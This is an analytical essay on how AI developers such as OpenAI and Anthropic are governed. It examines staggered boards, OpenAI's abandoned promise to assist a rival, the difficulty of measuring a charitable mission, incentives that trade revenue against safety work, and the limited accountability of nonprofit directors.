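In *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) used data from 1978 to 2015 to compare the value of the same companies before and after they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found that less valuable companies were more likely to stagger their boards in the first place. Values tended to rise after companies adopted staggered boards and to fall after they dropped them. In the published abstract, they claim a gain only for companies engaged in innovation and those whose relationships with customers, employees or partners matter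 most.

In 1990 Massachusetts made staggered boards the default for companies incorporated there and made it difficult to opt out. The value of these companies then rose more than that of similar companies incorporated elsewhere, according to Cremers and Sepe's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). This is better evidence than a comparison of companies that chose whether to stagger their boards, although other events in Massachusetts in those years could have contributed to the rise.

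Amihud and his co-authors disputed both results. They first reproduced them, using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. The negative effect that Bebchuk and Cohen found lost its statistical significance once they accounted for the companies' other defences, such as poison pills and large payments to departing executives. The positive effect also lost significance when they split the data into two periods to allow for changes in the companies over twenty years. They concluded that staggered boards help some companies and harm others, with no significant effect on average.

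Cremers, Sepe and Masconale replied that these tests were too weak to find an effect. Few companies change their board structure in any given year, and splitting the data leaves even fewer changes in each half. They found that the tests usually missed a real effect built into simulated data.

Their reply gives good reason not to read "no significant effect" as "no effect", but it does not establish a positive effect for most companies. Both groups seem right to reject Bebchuk and Cohen's result as evidence that staggered boards cause low value. The case for a benefit is strongest for innovative companies and, in other research that Cremers and colleagues cite, for companies that have recently gone public. AI developers fit that description, but the findings apply to them only weakly. Insiders hold most of the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic (which plans to stagger its board), so a hostile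 bidder could not win control however many shareholder meetings it waited for.

The favourable studies also suggest that staggered boards might help by making takeovers harder. This reassures suppliers and employees who have tied themselves to one company and could lose out if a new owner changed its strategy. Cremers and Sepe call this "bonding" and find more support for it than for the popular idea that staggered boards protect managers from impatient investors.

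### When a company should end

A commercial board values the company's survival only as a means to shareholder value. If a buyer will pay $10 a share for a company that would be worth $8 on its own, the directors have a good reason to sell. If a drug developer's only drug fails and the company has $300 million left, the directors may do better to propose dissolving it than to spend the money looking for another idea. In Delaware, dissolving a company normally requires a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the shares. The company must pay or provide for its creditors before its shareholders receive anything.

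In the craigslist case, the directors treated the continuity of the site's culture as an end in itself. The court applied the *Unocal* test to their rights plan and did not accept that goal.

A charity has no share price or takeover bids from which its board could learn that it would be worth more closed than open. The American charity now called the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio. After an effective vaccine arrived in 1955, its leaders could have closed it, but they turned to birth defects instead. That was a defensible use of an excellent fundraising network, but it shows how easily an organisation can outlive its original purpose.

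### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made a much more unusual commitment in its 2018 Charter, which is a statement of principles, not its legal charter. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

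A commercial board could hardly make such a promise. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion steps aside, and its customers and engineers move to a rival, whose value rises by $900 billion. Investors as a whole lose $100 billion. If the rival can then test its models more slowly, and this lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit is $100 billion, enough to offset that loss. But the first company's shareholders have lost the entire $1 trillion. Their directors could agree only if the rival paid a good price for the business, while a board that serves humanity could, at least in principle, give it away.

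A mission can require a board to end its organisation when another group would pursue the mission better with the same people and equipment, or when the organisation's very presence in a race makes the outcome worse. Both conditions are hard to recognise from inside the organisation. OpenAI's directors would have to judge that a rival was close to AGI, was ahead of them and shared their values. The Charter names no outside party to make that judgment and leaves the terms of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements".

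Events in 2026 suggest how easily directors could decide in good faith that the conditions did not hold. According to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), OpenAI's leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra that September. The clause applies only if a rival gets there first, so it would not cover a race that OpenAI was leading or in which several companies were level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A board that believed him could doubt that any competitor deserved its help. It could also argue that less careful developers would set the pace if OpenAI withdrew, although any developer that considers itself careful could make the same argument.

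OpenAI has since given the promise less prominence. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026, leaves it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before it goes further. He also promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not explain why the promise is missing. The Charter itself was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

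### Who would resist an ending

The clause had probably lost much of its force years earlier. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a senior safety researcher at OpenAI in 2019, when Microsoft first invested. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the clause was his top safety demand in those negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. An investor has reason to want a veto, because without one it would be paying for a company that might hand its work to a competitor.

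Employees have a similar reason. OpenAI pays them an average of $1.5 million each in stock, according to Fortune, and that stock could become worthless if the company gave its business away. The law locks capital into a company, but employees can leave. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced within three days that it had hired him (Fortune, 2023). If a board ordered its researchers to stop, they might continue the same work somewhere else.

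Lenders and suppliers count on years of payments. In his principles, Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Companies that build data centres for OpenAI, and the banks that finance them, need it to keep operating. If it couldn't pay its debts, they could also block it from giving away assets, because the law generally prohibits such gifts. Customers who have built products around OpenAI's models would have to pay to rebuild them if it stopped. If they took the clause seriously, they would have a reason to choose another supplier from the start. This is the bonding argument in reverse, because a credible promise to stop discourages the commitments a company needs to compete.

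OpenAI's leaders have recently preferred plans that don't require any company to disappear. In September 2026, Altman hinted at a joint safety pact with rivals (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Investors, employees and customers could accept a slowdown for every developer much more easily than the end of one company. But competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Oreskovic notes that AI executives expect to need the government's consent.

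## Charitable purpose: why success is hard to define and measure

A board that may have to close its organisation for the sake of its mission needs to know what would count as achieving that mission. A charity has no share price, so its directors have to judge success against the purpose in its charter, and founders often write purposes that nobody could check.

### Why people trust an organisation that cannot pay out its profits

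Charities may make a profit. A university that takes in $500 million and spends $480 million can put the remaining $20 million into a laboratory or save it, but can't hand it to the people who control the university. Henry Hansmann named this rule the non-distribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). The rule still allows reasonable salaries. OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, contains a typical version. The certificate irrevocably dedicates the organisation's property to its purposes and bars directors, officers and other private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government.

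Hansmann used the constraint to explain why nonprofits exist. Suppose a donor pays $100 to feed a family in a famine abroad. She will never meet the family, so a relief company could spend $10 on food and pay its shareholders the other $90 without her knowing. A nonprofit's managers could also skimp on the food, but they have less reason to because they couldn't keep the $90. Relatives who choose a nursing home similarly can't see how the staff treat a confused patient at night. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, since a contract does little for buyers who can't tell whether the seller has kept it. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a *Columbia Law Review* article from December 2025, still calls contract failure the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

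*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an earlier reply in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts a refined version of the theory for donors but not for customers, whose reasons for using nonprofits are different. OpenAI has had both donors and customers. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and others, says OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit. People who pay for ChatGPT can judge fairly well whether its answers help them. But neither donors nor customers can easily tell how OpenAI's technology affects everyone else, the people its mission is mostly about.

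A more recent article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than commercial firms, and calls it a mistake to compare what managers of each would gain from cheating. The objection has some force, because a manager tempted to cheat also weighs the risk. A nonprofit manager may have less to gain, but may also face less risk because no owners are watching the accounts.

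Even where the nondistribution constraint works as Hansmann hoped, it only removes a motive for cheating. It doesn't help the honest directors of a relief charity choose between food and wells, or between this year's famine and next year's. At OpenAI, the constraint binds only the Foundation, not the commercial company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic are for

For years, OpenAI's legal charter and its tax returns described its purpose differently. The charter, called the certificate of incorporation, binds the directors. The tax returns, which charities file every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), include a description of OpenAI's mission.

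In its original certificate, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It added that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable". OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. Since then, according to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI's purpose has been "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

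The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns changed more often. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Mission in OpenAI's tax return |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need for a financial return; help the world build "safe AI technology"; spread the benefits widely and evenly; share plans and capabilities openly |
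| 2018 | Drops the promise of openness |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the last change. He reads the removal of "safely", and of the promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. The timing gives his reading some support, since Altman signed the tax return in November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI completed the restructuring that let investors hold ordinary shares in its commercial arm.

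But the new sentence had been in OpenAI's legal charter since 2020, so OpenAI may simply have changed its tax return to match. "Safely" had appeared in only two returns, although the phrase "safe AI technology" went back to 2016. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 also still uses the word further down, where it describes the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, and it did not change the directors' legal duties.

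Even so, it is harder to show that OpenAI has failed to live up to the shorter sentence. Its return for 2023 had given critics several phrases to compare with its conduct. They could ask, for instance, whether it was free of financial pressure, or whether it was making the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The wording of the returns also has some legal weight of its own, because the IRS can use it, as Willison notes, to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. If a court found the certificate ambiguous, it might look at outside evidence of what OpenAI meant, which could include the returns.

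The restructuring left the mission in the Foundation's certificate unchanged and gave the commercial company an identical one, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The company's own certificate names that mission as its public benefit, according to Not for Private Gain's *November update*. No court has ruled on what the mission requires. Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that his case failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the jury did not decide whether they had abandoned it.

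In a companion note, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version up to 2024 replaces the last phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", which is broader and even harder to check.

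OpenAI's stated purpose describes an outcome, which in principle the company could bring about by helping another developer or by closing. Anthropic's describes an activity, developing AI responsibly, so it would be awkward for its directors to argue that the company could best serve its purpose by ceasing to develop AI. Outsiders can check whether a company behaved responsibly, for example whether it ran the tests it promised, long before they learn how humanity fared. But a company could behave responsibly throughout and still contribute to a bad outcome.

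### Four boards, one mission

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that diagnoses illness as well as a specialist, and plans to offer it free around the world. In testing, the model occasionally gave a novice useful help with making a dangerous virus. Fixing this would take six months, and a competitor will probably release a similar model in three. Would releasing the model now or fixing it first better serve OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity?

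One board might think the mission is mainly to prevent disasters, and it would therefore wait six months. Delaware's attorney general seems to read the mission this way, since her announcement in Delaware News (2025) refers to the nonprofit's "public safety mission".

Another might stress the word "all". People who cannot see a doctor would lose most from the delay, because rich patients already have specialists. A board that cared mainly about spreading the benefits would release the model now and watch for misuse.

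A third board might decide that humanity will do best if a careful developer stays ahead. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. OpenAI's agreement with investors, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), states the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", which suggests that building AGI is part of the mission. This board would sell the model to vetted business customers before the competitor arrived, use the revenue to train the next model, and hold back the free version.

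OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a different account in a 2019 interview, which Not for Private Gain quotes. He said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. A board that agreed with him would delay its own model and give the competitor its test results, so that the other model wasn't released with the same flaw.

All four boards could act in good faith, and each could cite something that OpenAI or a regulator has written. It is also unclear what it means to benefit *all* of humanity. A model that helps nearly everyone but puts a million translators out of work may not meet that standard, yet a board that required every person to benefit could hardly release anything.

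### Conflicting goals, late results and unclear causes

OpenAI could make its purpose less vague by writing down what it means by safety, access and progress, but it would then have several clear goals that still conflict. After the restructuring, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* listed work on tools for everybody, safe systems, faster scientific discovery and global resilience. On its website, which Ebrahim quotes, OpenAI writes that the mission requires it to advance "capability, safety, and positive impact" simultaneously, which it can't do in the invented case. Jensen's complaint about managers with more than one objective applies fully here.

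In its 2024 tax return, for example, OpenAI reported as achievements that it had made its o1-mini model available free, previewed its video model Sora, published safety research and created the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI thus counted both releasing models and setting up a committee that can stop a release as progress towards its mission.

The California Attorney General's memorandum is meant to settle one of these conflicts. On questions of safety and security, it requires the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. The directors therefore cannot release the diagnostic model for profit, but they may still be able to release it to help patients, who are also part of humanity. The committee may halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but the memorandum gives it no rule for deciding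 when to do so.

Ranking the goals would help with the conflict between them, but the board would still have to wait for results. A hospital can count infections every month, but if the diagnostic model came out in 2027 and somebody used its advice to make a virus in 2031, most of the directors who approved it might have left by then. A company's new drug can also take ten years to reach patients, but investors who expect it to succeed bid up the shares long before then, and those who are wrong lose money. Few people are paid to forecast as carefully what a charity will do for humanity.

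Even when outcomes are known, it may be impossible to attribute them to one organisation. If OpenAI waits six months and no epidemic follows, nobody can tell whether the wait prevented one. If the competitor's model causes an epidemic in the meantime, OpenAI's caution may have only kept a useful model from patients. Measuring OpenAI's contribution would require knowing how AI would have developed without it. This is harder because, under the Charter, the mission also counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI. Since every large developer has learned from its research, OpenAI could claim some credit for almost any good outcome and blame a bad one on another developer's model.

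### What a bonus for revenue does to safety

A board has to pay its executives and tell them what to work on before it knows whether it is succeeding, and only part of their work shows up in the accounts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer rewards only the part it can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

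In a simple version of the model, an executive divides her effort between revenue, which the board can measure, and safety, which it can't. She is happy to put in ten units of effort, finds any more tiring, and doesn't care how she divides them. The organisation needs both kinds of work, so its benefit in the model is the units spent on revenue multiplied by the units spent on safety. If she spends none on either one, the benefit is zero.

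If the board pays her a flat salary, she is indifferent to how she divides her effort between safety and revenue. She has no reason to refuse when the board asks for five units of each, and the benefit is 25. Now suppose the board adds a bonus of $1,000 for each unit she spends on revenue. Each unit she moves from safety to revenue earns her another $1,000 and takes no extra effort, so she gains by moving units until none are left on safety.

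| Pay | Effort on revenue | Effort on safety | Benefit to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary and a small bonus for revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary and a large bonus for revenue | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A one-dollar bonus would have the same effect. A large bonus might persuade her to work twelve units, but she would spend them all on revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that under these assumptions the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. In their version, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail.

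The result depends heavily on the assumption that only total effort matters to her. Real executives may care about safety themselves, or grow tired of doing nothing but sales, in which case a small bonus shifts only some of their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a formula for such cases. If the revenue figures reveal effort exactly, and the executive still does some of each kind of work, it reduces to:

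best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on revenue, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on safety. The C terms describe how tiring the work is. C₂₂ is how much more tiring safety work becomes with each extra unit of safety effort, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring it becomes with each extra unit of revenue effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety effort that each extra unit of revenue effort displaces.

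Suppose a unit of revenue work is worth $3 million (B₁) and a unit of safety work is worth $4 million (B₂). If each unit of revenue work displaces half a unit of safety work, the board should pay a bonus of $1 million per unit of revenue work. If it displaces nine-tenths of a unit, the board should instead impose a penalty of $0.6 million per unit. But if revenue work makes safety work easier, so that each unit adds half a unit of safety work, the best bonus rises to $5 million per unit.

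So it matters a lot whether commercial work at an AI company crowds out safety work or supports it. It probably does both. Engineers who stop an AI system from inventing facts make it safer and easier to sell. But each extra week of testing before a release delays revenue. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date, which is the kind of displacement the model predicts.

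### Flat pay, separate jobs and better measures

Flat pay is the simplest remedy, and the non-distribution constraint works in a similar way. Both weaken the reward for increasing a measured surplus by sacrificing quality that nobody can see. But the executive in the example did the right thing on a flat salary only because the board knew it wanted five units of each and told her so. If directors can't agree on what their mission requires, they can't give that kind of instruction. OpenAI's pay is also far from flat, since the stock it gives employees amounts to a bonus for whatever investors can see and like.

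Another remedy is to divide the work between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the hardest to another, with weak ones. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits this advice reasonably well. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and, under the California Attorney General's memorandum, cannot be a director of the commercial company. But some tasks cannot be separated. A factory worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and the engineers who train a model make choices about its safety that no committee could fully reverse later.

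Employers can also use rules instead of rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they restrict people most tightly where performance is hardest to measure, which is a sympathetic explanation of bureaucracy. A rule that no AI model may be sold until outside testers have finished evaluating it would protect safety work without anyone having to measure how well people did it.

A board could adopt better measures, such as the number of serious incidents or the time outside experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Each new measure makes some safety work visible but draws effort away from work that isn't measured. If managers receive a bonus when reported incidents fall, they can earn it by preventing incidents or by discouraging reports. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A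 board that publishes goals for its mission likewise risks encouraging people to game them.

### Companies cannot see the long run either

A defender of mission-driven boards could reply that long-run shareholder value can't be observed directly either. Holmstrom and Milgrom would agree with much of this. They describe assets as "notoriously hard to value" and note that accountants mostly value them at their original cost. A company with no charitable purpose can therefore also have a multitask problem, since a manager with a bonus for this year's sales has a strong incentive to neglect the machines and the company's reputation.

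Companies, however, have a remedy that charities lack. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The chains could safely give franchisees a strong incentive because franchisees also owned the future value of their restaurants. If they let the kitchen get dirty to save money, they would lose customers later and could sell the business for less. A company can imitate this by paying executives in shares that they must hold for many years.

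A charity cannot give its directors a share of the good it will do for humanity in 2050, because nobody owns that good or could sell it. The non-distribution constraint also forbids the charity from paying them an equivalent amount of its own money. This constraint gives donors a reason to trust the charity, but it rules out one of the best ways to make managers care about the distant future.

Some charities nevertheless measure their results well. One that hands out mosquito nets can rely on randomised trials, which found that insecticide-treated nets cut deaths among young children by roughly a sixth. Its results are easier to measure because it has one main goal, the effects appear within a year or two, and the trials compared places with and without nets. Its directors probably know more about what the charity is achieving than the shareholders of a young technology company know about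 what that company will be worth in twenty years.

Success is therefore hard to measure much more because of OpenAI's purpose than because of its nonprofit form. If its founders had instead set up a charity to publish independent safety tests of every major AI model within a month of its release, the board would know each year whether the charity had succeeded. But the charity could succeed every year and AGI could still go badly for humanity.

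## Accountability: who can remove or sue a director

Shareholders who lose faith in a company's directors can vote against them, sue them on the company's behalf or sell their shares, but critics of a charity's directors can usually only complain. In practice the difference is smaller, because shareholders rarely use their powers and some charities depend on donors who can stop giving.

| Check | Commercial company | Charity without members |
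|---|---|---|
| Removal | Shareholders vote | Fellow directors vote, or a court orders it |
| Lawsuits | Almost any shareholder can sue for the company | Mainly the attorney general can sue |
| Money | The share price falls | Donors stop giving |
| Takeover | A bidder buys control and replaces the board | None |
| Outside scrutiny | Securities regulators, analysts, press | Attorney general, tax authorities, press |

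### Voting directors out

In most company elections, the board's candidates run unopposed. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Many large companies now require directors who don't win a majority to offer their resignation, but the board can often decline it. Directors of large American companies typically receive about 95% of the votes.

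For most shareholders, opposing a company's directors costs more than it is worth. Suppose better directors would raise the value of a $10 billion company by 5%, and a campaign to elect them costs $10 million. The shareholder who runs the campaign has to pay for it.

| Stake | Value of the stake | Gain if the campaign succeeds | Gain minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100,000 | $5,000 | −$9,995,000 |
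| 1% | $100 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $25 million | +$15 million |

The shareholders as a group would gain $500 million, but even the owner of a $100 million stake is better off waiting for someone else to run the campaign. Lucian Bebchuk found in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (2007) that between 1996 and 2005, challengers made only about a dozen attempts a year to replace the directors of an American public company and run it differently, mostly at small companies.

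A small investor can still win board seats if large ones support it. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the votes of the big index fund managers. Directors may give in to shareholders' demands to avoid a campaign, so the number of campaigns understates the influence of the vote. But at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, insiders hold most of the votes and could defeat a campaign even if every public shareholder supported it.

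The directors of a self-perpetuating charity do not face election. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that, under California law, only a fellow director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general may ask a judge to remove a director. Judges have granted such requests. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, cited two veterans' charities whose directors lost their positions, one after a jury verdict in 2018 and the other under a settlement in 2013. The attorney general had brought both cases.

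### Why donors accept a board they cannot remove

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen offered an explanation for why people give money on these terms in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divided a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. A shopkeeper can safely do all four because she bears the losses from her own mistakes. Managers who spend other people's money don't, so Fama and Jensen argued that they should only propose and carry out decisions, and that somebody else should approve and check them.

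In a large company the board oversees managers, and shareholders' votes and the threat of a takeover give it some reason to do this well, but a charity has neither. The non-distribution constraint stops anyone from taking a charity's donations as profit, but its managers can still waste them or overpay themselves. If those managers also controlled the board, donors would have little protection. Fama and Jensen therefore expected donor-funded organisations to have few or no managers among their voting directors, and to have outsiders instead, often large donors who serve without pay. These directors have put their own money at risk, and their continued giving reassures smaller donors. Having the board choose its own successors also helps, because the managers then can't choose them.

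The theory explains why a charity needs an outside board better than it explains why outside directors would work hard. Large donors may watch their own money carefully, but a director who gives nothing and answers to nobody has only conscience and reputation as incentives.

### What Karnofsky found on nonprofit boards

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* gives a discouraging account of how such boards behave. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, but he says the essay is not about any particular organisation.

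He describes directors with great power, little engagement, unclear responsibility and almost no accountability. Formally they control everything, but they have other jobs, spend a few hours a year on this one and often know almost nothing about the organisation. Because the directors share responsibility for everything, each can assume that somebody else is watching. Only the other directors can remove one who does the job badly.

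Karnofsky knows nonprofit boards well but has no experience of for-profit ones. He guesses that about half of what he says applies to both. In his view, a company's directors at least know they are supposed to make the company more valuable, and shareholders can replace them if they don't. He probably overestimates this check, because shareholders seldom replace directors.

His remedy is for directors to do a few things thoroughly and otherwise stay out of the way. Above all, they should judge the chief executive's performance, because poor performance at a charity may not show up as losses or shareholder anger. They also shouldn't defer to the chief executive about who sits on the board, about risks that could ruin the organisation for any successor, or about agreements that would reduce the board's own powers. One such agreement, in 2019, gave Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's promise to join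 forces with a competitor.

The most important test of a director is whether they would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, that would be good for the mission. A director who passes must care enough about the mission to argue over it, but also be willing to sit quietly through years of meetings when nothing is wrong. Karnofsky complains that charities tend to pick celebrities and fundraisers instead.

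The test is sensible, but directors can apply it only if they know what the mission requires. Karnofsky admits this difficulty and gives the example of a charity whose mission is to "Help animals everywhere". A director who wants to help as many animals as possible might dismiss a chief executive for neglecting farm animals, while one who values the charity's traditional work with pets would keep that executive. OpenAI's directors would have the same problem if they disagreed about whether its mission puts safety or access first.

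Readers who commented on the essay thought it had overlooked funders. One wrote that large funders of small charities have enormous power and often investigate them thoroughly. A retired consultant described a grant-funded government agency whose new head asked the staff who administered its grants for summaries of their work. Many refused because reports to the funders came first. Other readers doubted that directors have much power in an ordinary year, when a mid-level employee may influence the organisation more. If a charity is really one founder's project, dismissing the founder may end it, so the board can realistically only support the founder or close the charity. Several European charities let their members elect directors every year or two instead of having the board choose its own successors, although the average member may know too little to judge the directors.

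The point about funders is the strongest of these replies. It corrects Karnofsky's claim that the board is the only reliable check on a chief executive, but it also means that the charity answers to its funders, who may not want what its beneficiaries need. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

### Share prices and donations

Shareholders who can't win a vote can sell their shares, though this leaves the buyer with the same problem. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes executives' own shares worth less and new capital more expensive. The lower price may also attract a takeover bidder, unless insiders hold most of the votes or the board has strong defences.

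The nearest equivalent for a charity is a donor who stops giving. Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and one of its largest donors, threatened this in September 2017, when his co-founders were considering a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quotes his email to them in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit he later brought. Musk told them to leave or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

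A donor's threat to withhold money works only while the organisation needs that money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new commercial arm in 2019, $2 billion in 2021, $10 billion in 2023 and $750 million in late 2024, in total about a hundred times what OpenAI raised in donations. A large funder could still put pressure on OpenAI, but the largest funder was now an investor who expected a return.

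### Attorneys general, tax authorities and the press

A state attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors and ask a court to replace them. A shortage of staff weakens this oversight. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Lott, Boris and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent employees, not all of them lawyers, in the state offices that oversee charities. Nearly a third of those offices had less than one full-time-equivalent employee. The United States had about 1.4 million registered nonprofits at the time, or roughly 4,000 for each employee.

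This probably matters less for OpenAI than for a local food bank. According to OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent more than a year reviewing its restructuring before approving it in October 2025. But both offices have many other duties, and their charity lawyers have far more practice tracing missing money than judging whether an AI model is safe to release. The attorneys general are also politicians who choose which cases to bring, and nobody can easily force them to act.

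The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, but that penalty is too severe for most offences. It can also tax the people who profit from them. If a charity overpays an executive by $1 million, the executive owes a tax of $250,000 and must return the excess or owe another $2 million. This rule protects the charity's money but does little to protect its mission, since a board that pays modest salaries breaks no tax rule by releasing a dangerous model. In recent years the IRS has examined only one or two of every thousand returns from exempt organisations.

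Journalists can investigate anything, including lawful decisions. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. The press can embarrass a board quickly, but it depends on insiders willing to talk, and such agreements discourage them from doing so. It also can't make directors resign if they are prepared to wait for the story to pass.

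### Who may bring a case

Courts hear a case only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it, which shareholders get almost automatically. If directors harm their company, a shareholder can file a derivative suit to enforce the company's rights against them. The company receives any damages, and the lawyers usually charge nothing unless they win, so the shareholder needs neither a large stake nor much money. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's pay in 2018. A Delaware judge cancelled the package, worth about $56 billion, in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

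Derivative suits rarely cost directors their own money. A shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of its members couldn't consider the request impartially. The business judgment rule then protects directors who made honest mistakes, and insurance pays for most settlements. Black, Cheffins and Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that over 25 years, outside directors of American public companies had paid from their own pockets in only 13 cases. Since 2025, Texas, now the legal home of Tesla and SpaceX, has let public companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the 3% minimum, which for a company worth $1 trillion would be $30 billion in stock.

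OpenAI is supposed to benefit humanity, but members of the public cannot sue when they think it has failed. If they could, charities would spend donations on lawyers, so American courts traditionally left the enforcement of charitable purposes to the attorney general and the people who run the charity. Donors had no standing either, since a gift belongs to the charity once it is made. In Fortune (2025), the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent, who can't control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

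California has gradually relaxed this rule, as Gonzalez Rogers explains. In 1964 its Supreme Court let a charity's trustees sue alongside the attorney general, partly because it was impractical to rely on one official. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor said the university had failed to hire anyone qualified, and under the gift's conditions a breach meant the money should move to another medical school. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, did not let donors who create a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition does.

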